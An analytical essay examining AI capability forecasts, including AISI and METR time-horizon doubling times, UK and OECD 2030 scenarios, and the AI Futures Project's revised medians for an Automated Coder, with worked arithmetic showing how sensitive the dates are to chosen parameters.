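Adding Mythos Preview barely changes the trend in METR's data, but in AISI's data the model is far above the trend line. AI may have improved more at hacking than at software work in general, or METR's tasks may have been unable to measure the full jump. Neither suite has long enough tasks to show which explanation is right.

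Two organizations can agree on the doubling time and still disagree about when models will reach a given time horizon. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes on his cyber tasks, while AISI put it at over an hour on its own tasks. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or about 16 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. For cyber tasks too, the estimated doubling time depends on the period measured. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

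AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model and says that the evidence does not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold". A planner who uses the 4.7-month doubling time to calculate a date, as in the table above, goes further than AISI does.

### How the figure lost its conditions

Ministers cited a doubling time before AISI had published its new estimate. On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that according to AISI "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They did not mention task length, the 80% success rate or the token limit.

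They also did not explain where the four months came from. It could be 4.7 rounded down, AISI's fit to METR's software data, or a new estimate that included Mythos Preview. A doubling time of 4.7 months means growth of 5.9x a year and one of four months means 8x, while the old eight months meant 2.8x. The phrase "capabilities are doubling" is also much broader than anything AISI measured. A model that can do hacking tasks twice as long may not be able to do twice as much damage, and AISI said explicitly that its results do not show how models would fare against defended systems in the real world.

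A government notice about the letter, published on WiredGov as *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, attributes the four-month figure to AISI's "latest report", but AISI later described its February estimate as internal. The trade publication Computer Weekly repeated the ministers' wording almost exactly. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, an adviser at the security company Huntress said that the doubling every four months was "twice the pace recorded just months ago" and should stop every business leader in their tracks. That comparison treats eight months as a measured pace, although AISI had published it as an upper bound.

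The loss probably did little harm to the letter's readers. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings. They noted that they would recommend the same measures against ordinary attacks. These measures are sensible whether the doubling time is four months or eight, but a company deciding how long it can keep an old system running would need a better estimate.

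When AISI published the details in May, some journalists restored the conditions but made new mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives both the 80% success rate and the token limit. But it attributes the 4.2-month doubling time for software tasks to METR, so readers can't tell that AISI calculated both of the figures that seem to confirm each other. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* presents 4.7 months as the pace of the newer models, but AISI made that estimate before testing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and reported that both had substantially exceeded that trend.

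## The OECD and UK government scenarios for 2030

Two months before the ministers' letter, an OECD working paper had used a much longer doubling time. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises its members on economic policy. It presents the scenarios as a baseline for analysing future developments, though the paper does not represent its official views.

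Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. The paper's annex on trend extrapolation still chooses a central value for software, METR's doubling time of seven months. Most of the differences between the scenarios come from different assumptions about that doubling time after 2025.

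### Four scenarios from one doubling time

The annex starts from the length of software task that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete with a 50% success rate. In the scenario called Progress Continues, this length doubles every seven months. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so the second takes 9.1 months and the third 11.8. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the second takes 6.3 months and the third 5.7. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once and then stops growing.

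In the four scenarios for mid-2030, the best AI systems can do software tasks of about four hours if progress stalls, two days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues pair each scenario with a historical precedent. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones, computer chips doubled in power every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially. These precedents make the four patterns of progress believable, but they give no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 20%, and Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary".

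To see how much depends on that percentage, let the first doubling take D months and each later one take q times as long as the one before. A 10% shortening means q = 0.9. The total time for n doublings is

T = D + Dq + Dq² + … + Dqⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by q gives the same series moved along by one term. Subtracting it from the original removes everything except the first term and the new last one, so T − qT = D − Dqⁿ, and

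T = D(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If q is 1, the total time is nD. If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total time never exceeds D/(1 − q).

Hobbs and colleagues ran a sensitivity test on the accelerated scenario. They report that it would come about in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 with 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration at all. They do not specify the task length they had in mind, but the formula reproduces all their dates if the scenario requires about 20 doublings from August 2025. (Anything from roughly 19.5 to 21 fits.)

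| Each doubling takes | Time for 20 doublings | Date from the formula | Date in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less than the last | 23 months | July 2027 | 2027 |
| 10% less | 61 months | September 2030 | 2030 |
| 3% less | 106 months | June 2034 | 2034 |
| The same | 140 months | April 2037 | 2037 |

So a parameter that the paper describes as close to arbitrary moves the forecast arrival of human-level AI by a decade. The 2027 date is an extreme case. With 30% shortening, the upper limit D/(1 − q) is 23.3 months, so AI reaches every task length, however great, by July 2027. Choosing that q therefore settles the date, whatever threshold defines human-level AI.

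Twenty doublings from GPT-5's level would also mean tasks of 2.4 million hours, or about 1,200 working years. Hobbs and colleagues stop their task-length projections at one month because they think the measure breaks down beyond it, yet the level implied by their sensitivity test is almost 12 doublings past that point. A further problem with the 2037 date, which they acknowledge, is that energy and other limits may prevent developers from scaling up at the present rate after 2030.

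The two percentages are also unequal. Lengthening each doubling by 30% moves the date of reaching the paper's one-month limit from mid-2030 to the end of 2040, while shortening each by 10% moves it only to January 2029. If Hobbs and colleagues had used 10% in both directions, Progress Slows would reach the limit in August 2032. Much of the contrast between the published scenarios therefore comes from the unequal percentages, though a reader could easily conclude from it that a slowdown would matter far more than an acceleration.

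### Seven domains, seven doubling times

The annex covers seven kinds of task, including software. For the other six, Hobbs and colleagues took doubling times from METR's comparison across domains, which converts scores on existing benchmarks into task lengths. These doubling times range from 2.5 to 20 months.

| Kind of task | Length at 50% success, 2025 | Doubling time | Mid-2030, Progress Slows | Mid-2030, Progress Continues |
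|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | over 1 month | 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 17 days | over 1 month |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 hours | over 1 month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2 days | 24 days |
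| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 10 hours | 1 day |

(The entry of "1 month" for scientific questions under Progress Continues is probably missing a "more than", since the slower scenario has a longer task.)

The projection for computer use shows how much a small difference in doubling time matters over five years. In 2025, AI systems could handle computer-use tasks of less than two minutes and software tasks of more than two hours. If both trends continue, computer use will overtake software by 2030, because the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months in computer use and every seven months in software. This may happen, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the trends outside software rest on less data. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about using the four-month doubling time to predict that computer use will close a seventyfold gap and overtake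 software.

The table also doesn't give a general doubling time for AI. GPT-5's successors would reach the one-month limit in 2039 if the length of software tasks they can complete grew as slowly as it does for driving tasks, and in May 2027 if it grew at the rate for scientific questions. A planner concerned with office work, for example, has to decide which of these tasks office work most resembles.

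### Replacing the seven months

Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025. In January 2026, a month before the paper came out, METR published the doubling times of 131 and 89 days for models since 2023 and since 2024. Putting these into the annex's formulas, with everything else unchanged, gives the following dates for the one-month limit:

| Scenario | 7 months | 131 days | 89 days |
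|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Slows | end of 2040 | end of 2034 | end of 2031 |
| Progress Continues | mid-2030 | August 2028 | August 2027 |
| Progress Accelerates | January 2029 | September 2027 | January 2027 |

With a doubling time of 131 days, Progress Continues reaches the limit five months before Progress Accelerates does with a doubling time of seven months. So the starting year chosen for METR's trend line matters more here than the choice between two scenarios that the paper presents as different futures. A government that prepared for Progress Continues as published, and then saw AI systems do month-long tasks in the summer of 2028, might believe that progress had accelerated when it could have just continued at the rate of recent years.

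METR's measurements overtook the slower projections almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Progress Stalls has software tasks levelling off at 4.6 hours, and even Progress Accelerates does not reach 12 hours until November 2026. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of task suite, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Correcting for that raises the plateau to about seven hours and brings the accelerated path to 12 hours in August 2026, still half a year after Opus 4.6 was released. The Opus 4.6 measurement is too uncertain to rule out a plateau somewhat above the paper's, but it does make the seven-month rate look slow as a description of "current" progress.

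*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how AI coding agents affect the software business, provides similar evidence from a later test. It fitted a trend using only frontier models released before the coding-agent era and compared that trend with later results. The older trend understated later progress on the benchmark, although the paper cautions that changes in the mix of tasks and the selection of models may have contributed. This is evidence against assuming that an old rate still holds without checking it, but one past error does not show that the newest rate will last.

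### What counts as a month

The dates above use the annex's limit of 43,830 minutes, which is a full calendar month, including nights and weekends. That is 4.4 times the 167-hour working month that Kwa and colleagues use, a difference of 2.1 doublings.

At seven months per doubling, GPT-5's successors reach a working month in March 2029, about 15 months before they reach the annex's limit. At 131 days per doubling, they reach a working month in October 2027 and the annex's limit in August 2028. At 89 days, the dates are February 2027 and August 2027. People do not work around the clock, so a working month is closer to what most readers will understand by a month-long task.

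The shorter lengths have the same problem. The figure of 24 days for software in Progress Continues is 137 minutes doubled eight times, then converted to days of 24 working hours each. That is 585 hours, which would take an engineer about three and a half months. The scenario's written description has AI doing professional tasks that would take a person roughly a month. A reader who sees "24 days" beside "roughly a month" will think they agree, but the extrapolated task length is much longer than the one described.

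The annex's starting point is also in some doubt. Its text gives GPT-5 a horizon of 217 minutes, but its table gives 137. The larger number looks like a miswriting of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, and the 24-day result matches the smaller one. The difference is two-thirds of a doubling, or nearly five months at the annex's rate. Changing the doubling time has a much larger effect, but starting from 217 minutes would still have changed an entry in the paper. Eight doublings would give 39 days, so the software entry under Progress Continues would have read "more than a month", the same as under Progress Accelerates.

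### The scenarios in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers, also includes the four scenarios in its section on capabilities by 2030, which was prepared with the OECD. It keeps the descriptions, possible causes and historical precedents but omits the growth rates. Readers learn that progress might slow or accelerate, but not that "slow" means 30% longer per doubling. The report refers them to the OECD paper for the full analysis.

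Leaving out the numbers keeps anyone from mistaking the 10% for a finding, but it also means readers cannot update the scenarios when METR revises its doubling time. Someone checking in 2028 whether the world is on the "continues" path would have to judge from phrases such as "expert collaborators" rather than from a measurement.

The same section of the safety report includes a numerical projection, which starts with 30-minute software tasks that AI systems could complete 80% of the time and doubles the task length every seven months. At that rate, AI would do tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. A few pages later, in the scenario where progress continues, AI systems can do many professional tasks that might take a person a month.

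These two statements look inconsistent, although both describe a continuation of recent progress. Most of the difference comes from the success rate. In the OECD annex, GPT-5's 80% horizon is 26 minutes and its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, a gap of 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at the assumed rate. The rest comes, again, from the ambiguity of "days". Thirty minutes doubled eight times is 128 hours, which is just over five 24-hour days but 16 working days for an engineer. "Several days" is only loosely accurate, and a minister could reasonably picture much less than three weeks of work.

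The OECD's headline task lengths all use a 50% success rate, so AI would reach the same lengths later at a more dependable rate. Starting from 26 minutes, the 80% horizon reaches one working month in August 2030 if it doubles every seven months, and in September 2028 if it doubles every 131 days. *The Customer Is the Builder* reaches the same two dates from its own long-term and recent trends. It describes them as an extrapolation of benchmark performance, not a forecast of when AI could build and maintain complete software products. Even an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional settings, according to the safety report.

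The safety report finds little agreement among experts on which of the four scenarios is most likely, which leaves the choice to the reader. Readers are likely to choose Progress Continues because it is the only scenario that requires no argument about why the trend should change. This makes its doubling time the central value in practice, whether or not anyone intended it.

### The UK's scenarios

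The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It developed the scenarios with AISI and the science department so that officials across government could test their policies against a shared set of futures. Like the OECD paper, *AI Scenarios 2030* assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, but it lacks the OECD paper's formula for linking scenarios to a growth rate.

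In 2023, GO-Science identified five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, and gave each two extreme outcomes. Staff reduced the 32 possible combinations to 13 by removing the implausible or incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version uses the same method but adds job loss as a sixth uncertainty and rewrites every scenario with newer evidence. GO-Science scores each scenario's level of AI capability from 1 to 5, based on research and expert judgment.

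An annex groups the five scenarios into three capability trajectories. If progress slows, AI systems in 2030 can complete tasks that would take an experienced person days, in fields such as software and cybersecurity. If progress continues, they can complete tasks that would take a month or longer. If it takes off, they can pursue goals over any length of time. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario has no British equivalent, because GO-Science intends even the lowest score to mean systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

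GO-Science cites METR's measurements in its introduction, reporting that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a success rate of about 50% rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, which implies a doubling time of just over three months. METR's interval for the newer model is wide, but even its two ends imply doubling times of 2.3 and 3.7 months.

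In the annex on evidence, however, GO-Science says that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling approximately every seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 39 minutes by February 2026, not 12 hours. Both sets of figures come from METR, and each fairly describes a different period. GO-Science does not explain the discrepancy, and an official who relied on the annex would use a doubling time more than twice as long as the one the introduction implies.

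GO-Science did not calculate its trajectories from either rate, and it warns that the higher-capability scenarios are "not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark". This protects them from some of the problems with the OECD's arithmetic. The choice of rate still matters, because the trajectories are defined by whether progress slows, continues or takes off "based on current trends", and someone has to decide what the current trend is. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, AI systems reach tasks of a working month more than a year sooner at the three-month rate than at the seven-month one, and by mid-2030 even the seven-month rate leads to tasks of about a working year. All of these lengths fit "a month or longer", which has no upper limit, so it would be hard to tell from task lengths alone when the world had moved from the middle trajectory to the fastest one.

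The slow trajectory is harder to reconcile with the measurements. In Slow Burn, the scenario with the least disruption, progress slows only after 2028. If task lengths doubled every seven months until the end of that year, they would reach about 380 hours, or more than two working months, but the annex describes AI in 2030 as doing tasks that take days. The two would be consistent if GO-Science means tasks that AI completes dependably. If the horizon for 80% success were five times shorter, it would be about 76 hours, or nine to ten working days. GO-Science gives no success rate for its trajectories, so this reading is a guess.

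The OECD paper, the safety report and the UK scenarios also overlap in people and sources, so their agreement should not be counted as three separate judgments. Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for its input. Hobbs, by then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the UK scenarios. The sentence about robots in GO-Science's fastest trajectory closely follows the one in the OECD's Progress Accelerates. All three documents take the seven-month figure from METR. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but an error in a shared source would appear in all of them.

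GO-Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to examine its own plans. The department treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption instead of an uncertainty, so it kept the three scenarios in which AI progress continues or takes off and dropped the two in which it slows. Officials reasoned that the strategic question for health care is how the UK will deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. This is a sensible way to find weak points in a plan, since the faster scenarios put more strain on it. But this approach cannot show what happens to a hospital budget that counts on savings from AI if the technology arrives several years late.

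## The AI Futures Project's medians for automated coding

Unlike the OECD and the UK government, the AI Futures Project publishes probabilities, and it attributes each set to a named forecaster. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each put their own parameter values into a shared computer model, then adjust the output using their own judgment. Each forecaster's central estimate is a median, the date by which they consider an event as likely as not to have happened.

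In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note clarifying that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ because the event cannot come much sooner than next year but could come decades late, which gives the forecast a long tail. Kokotajlo's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, was then 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. Anyone who planned around 2027 was using a date one to three years earlier than these medians.

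### The errors in the first model

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. It criticized, among other things, the model's superexponential option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The starting time horizon has little effect on when such a curve reaches infinity.

The starting horizon has little effect on the forecast when each doubling is faster than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 5.5 months and the goal is a horizon of three working years at 80% success. Starting from GPT-5's 26 minutes in August 2025, the curve reaches that goal in 42 months. If GPT-5's horizon had been only 1.5 seconds, about a thousandth as long, it would take 50 months. With steady doublings, the same change would add four and a half years.

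The developers kept the accelerating curve and rebuilt much of the rest. Their account of the old model's faults came with its replacement in December 2025, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). With Lifland's median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizon growth accelerated and in September 2028 if it did not. The new one predicted December 2031. The developers divide the five-year gap between the two accelerating versions roughly as follows:

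| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come partly from an assumption the developers had not noticed they were making. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, even though ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to full automation, and a bug caused about half of that overestimate. Most of the five-year revision comes from changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI, since slower progress than expected on METR's 80% horizons explains only 0.6 years of it.

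Lifland distrusted the old model's output and set his own median later than it suggested, which he now thinks was right. He did the same with the new model, moving its median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030. These adjustments didn't come from a formula, and they are as large as the effect of many of the model's parameters.

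### How much easier each doubling gets

The new model's Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor sets how the effective compute needed to double the time horizon changes from one doubling to the next. Effective compute is the training compute that a developer would need to match the newest models using present-day methods. It rises when developers use more chips or find better algorithms. At a factor of 1, every doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. At 0.9, each takes 10% less than the one before, and above 1, each takes more.

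If effective compute grows steadily, the earlier formula for accelerating doublings gives the dates below. The calculation starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 26 minutes and a first doubling that takes 5.5 months, and it leaves out the rest of the model.

| 80% horizon required | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.95 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | November 2028 | November 2029 | March 2031 |
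| 3 working years | February 2029 | March 2030 | November 2031 |
| 125 working years | July 2029 | April 2031 | May 2034 |

Raising the horizon an Automated Coder needs from one year to 125 years barely changes the forecast when the factor is 0.9, but moves it by more than three years when the factor is 1.

The full model is even more sensitive to this factor. METR's range of 2028 to 2050 for the first Automated Coder comes from varying it. In a run described in the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, raising the factor to 0.99 put the milestone in January 2040. Kokotajlo reports that removing the acceleration from his own version delays the milestone by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of four months instead of 5.5, he gets 2030 even without acceleration. The delays are longer than in the table because growth in computing power and staff slows in the model,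 so any doublings that slip into the 2030s take longer.

The case for a factor below 1 is mainly theoretical. The developers expect that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doublings never reach. A physicist objected, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, that superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than anyone's career, perhaps ten years of actual programming. Steady doublings can reach that. The reply called this view reasonable and suggested modeling it by setting the factor to 1 and lowering the required horizon.

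That reply implies that the factor and the required horizon both depend on what a very long horizon means, so changing only one can produce a combination that nobody believes. Kokotajlo raises this problem with his own run without acceleration, where he doubts that he should have kept the required horizon at three years. Another commenter argued that the infinite horizon is a feature of METR's metric and does not show that AI will improve any faster. On that view, the acceleration should bring the forecast forward by less than it does in the model. That seems right unless the horizon itself is what makes an AI able to replace programmers.

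### What changed in April

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, because METR's new task suite showed a faster trend and the newest models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, citing how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6.

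The update does not divide Kokotajlo's 18-month shift between these changes, but some runs that Lifland posted in the comments allow a rough estimate. Kokotajlo's April parameters gave a date of June 2028. When Lifland lengthened the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months, the date moved to October 2028. If each half month of doubling time moves the date by four months, the cut from 5.5 to 4 months accounts for about a year of the shift.

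Next, Lifland raised the required horizon from one year to his own value of 125 years, which moved the date to December 2029. The increase added seven doublings and 14 months. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, it would have added 31 months, but the model's doublings are much shorter by that stage. Kokotajlo's other revision, lowering the required horizon from three years to one, removed only 1.6 doublings, so it probably moved his date by three or four months. Most of his shift therefore came from the change in doubling time.

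Opus 4.6's measured horizon helped shorten the doubling time in this revision, and the model's impressiveness also lowered the threshold. Both changes are fair if Kokotajlo saw the model do more useful work than its horizon implied, but a high score on METR's tasks alone would justify only the first.

The half-month difference between the two forecasters' doubling times is a matter of judgment. In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. Lifland attributes the remaining difference to still giving a little more weight than Kokotajlo to a return to the older, slower trend.

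Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree much more about the required horizon. Lifland thinks an Automated Coder must be more reliable and handle longer tasks. They also count parallel work differently. A project that takes a hundred programmers one year could count as one year or as a hundred. The milestone is also hard to observe. One reader pointed out that no company will ever have to choose between losing all its programmers and losing all its AI, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about whether AI had reached the milestone. The project acknowledged this weakness in its reply and asked for a better definition.

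Most people who use the model will not change the default parameters. The group switched the website's default from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's in January 2026 to reduce public confusion, according to a summary of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). With the April values, the switch moves the date they see from November 2029 to June 2028.

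Precise medians can also make forecasters' opinions look more stable than they are. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at his numbers more closely, he decided he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, and remarked that his views were evidently not very stable on reflection.

### A forecast from coding uplift

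By August 2026 the group had found a measure it preferred to the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

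Here u is the present uplift and U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists. Kokotajlo's medians are 2x for u, 20x for U and five months for the doubling time. Growing from u − 1 = 1 to U − 1 = 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The present uplift is uncertain. METR's study of programmers found 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Responses to an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgment Kokotajlo respects, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone would presumably be higher. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues for a value above 2x, based on Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI.

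| Present uplift | Doublings to 20x | Wait at 5 months | Date | Wait at 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 | 31 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 | 23 months |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 | 15 months |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 | 9 months |

The choice of threshold matters much less. In the full model, the uplift from an Automated Coder is 32x, and using that figure as the threshold adds less than four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where the two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 125.

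But AI can greatly speed up human programmers without being able to replace them. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the other 5% at their old speed, the uplift would be exactly 20x, but a company would still need its programmers to finish anything. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update similarly objected that evidence of AI working independently of human coders should count for much more. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, an assumption the three-parameter version builds into its threshold.

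### From 3.5 months to five

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is longer than his survey data suggest. Among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, the median uplift with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.25x. Seven months later, the survey on Claude Mythos Preview gave 4x. Uplift minus one had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each.

The AI Futures Project then adjusted for Mythos Preview's score being well above the long-run trend in Anthropic's capability scores. It replaced the model's actual release date with the date on which the trend would have reached that score, five or six months later. This lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

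Employees may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo argues that this would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown, which is correct if staff overstate the gain by the same proportion in both surveys. But he puts the uplift in August at 2x, half of what the survey found in April, so the exaggeration may have grown. If the true uplift with Mythos Preview was 2x and the earlier 1.25x was accurate, there were only two doublings, and each took over six months on the adjusted dates. One survey also reports a median among selected heavy users, while the other reports a geometric mean.

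Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" was that uplift doubles more slowly. If he had used 3.5 months and kept his other values, the formula would have given November 2027 instead of May 2028, so deferring to them moved the forecast later by up to six months.

Deference is a reasonable response to two data points of uneven quality, but it makes the forecasters' numbers less independent. Their colleagues' opinions also change. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt says he had expected AI time horizons to be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. He now puts the ratio at around 20 and has raised his estimate of this year's progress.

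### Three methods that agree

The August forecast combines three ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder has to be, based on METR's time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. For the revenue method, the group fitted a curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they use a present rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

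Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model combines them in a mixture:

P(milestone by date t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t)

The weights w add up to one, and each P is the probability from one method. When the three methods give similar dates, a mixture has roughly the same spread as its components. An average of independent measurements would be narrower, but the mixture is not, so any extra confidence has to come from the forecaster.

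Kokotajlo was "struck by the fact" that the methods gave nearly the same answer, and noted that he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head. Their agreement is some evidence, but each of the three methods sets only the capability level required for an Automated Coder. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same assumptions about computing power, staff and the help that AI gives to research. If those assumptions are wrong, all three dates will be wrong.

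The same people also chose the parameters for all three methods, and they had already published forecasts. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at the results before choosing parameters. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

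Kokotajlo also cites a fourth method, comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario. The group estimates that the world is moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, most of a year before the date from the uplift formula. Kokotajlo points out that a 60% pace would give early 2028 and calls the result another convergence, but 60% is below the group's range.

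His colleague Brendan Halstead concluded nearly the opposite, that his own version of the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. Lifland again moved his median later to allow for mistakes in the model, though by less than he had for the *AI 2027* model.

All the August forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The group admits that it was previously unclear about this. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Earlier medians are therefore not strictly comparable with the August ones. A government that wants to know when an Automated Coder will actually exist has to add its own estimate of any deliberate delay,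 including delays from its own laws.

### METR's simpler model

A forecaster who finds all these parameters hard to judge could use a model with fewer. Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) presents an eight-parameter model based on the AI Futures model. It assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, and its other assumptions are deliberately conservative. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

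Kwa's date is more than four years after Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for an Automated Coder, but the milestones differ, since an Automated Coder only has to replace programmers. The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher is a closer match because it makes human researchers unnecessary as well. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was 2031, a year or two before Kwa's date.

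Kwa also left out the developments that give the AI Futures model its fastest results, such as AI with better research judgment than any person. In most of his simulations, research output still rises 300 to 3,000 times by 2035. METR's note concludes that existing trends would probably still produce extremely powerful AI, only somewhat later. The broad conclusion therefore depends less on the acceleration factor, but Kwa started from the AI Futures model, so his result tests its more extreme assumptions and is not a wholly separate forecast.

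### The November revision

The group revised its August medians less than three months later. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given even odds of one before 2029. In the group's model this milestone comes after an Automated Coder, so the new forecast also implies an Automated Coder before the May 2028 date from the uplift formula.

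The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, in particular its guess that AI caused roughly 80% of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

A result this unlikely under a model is good evidence against the model or its parameters, provided the measurement is sound. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and a value near the bottom would have been much less improbable under the model. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for the miss without reaching strong conclusions, and they warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made errors.

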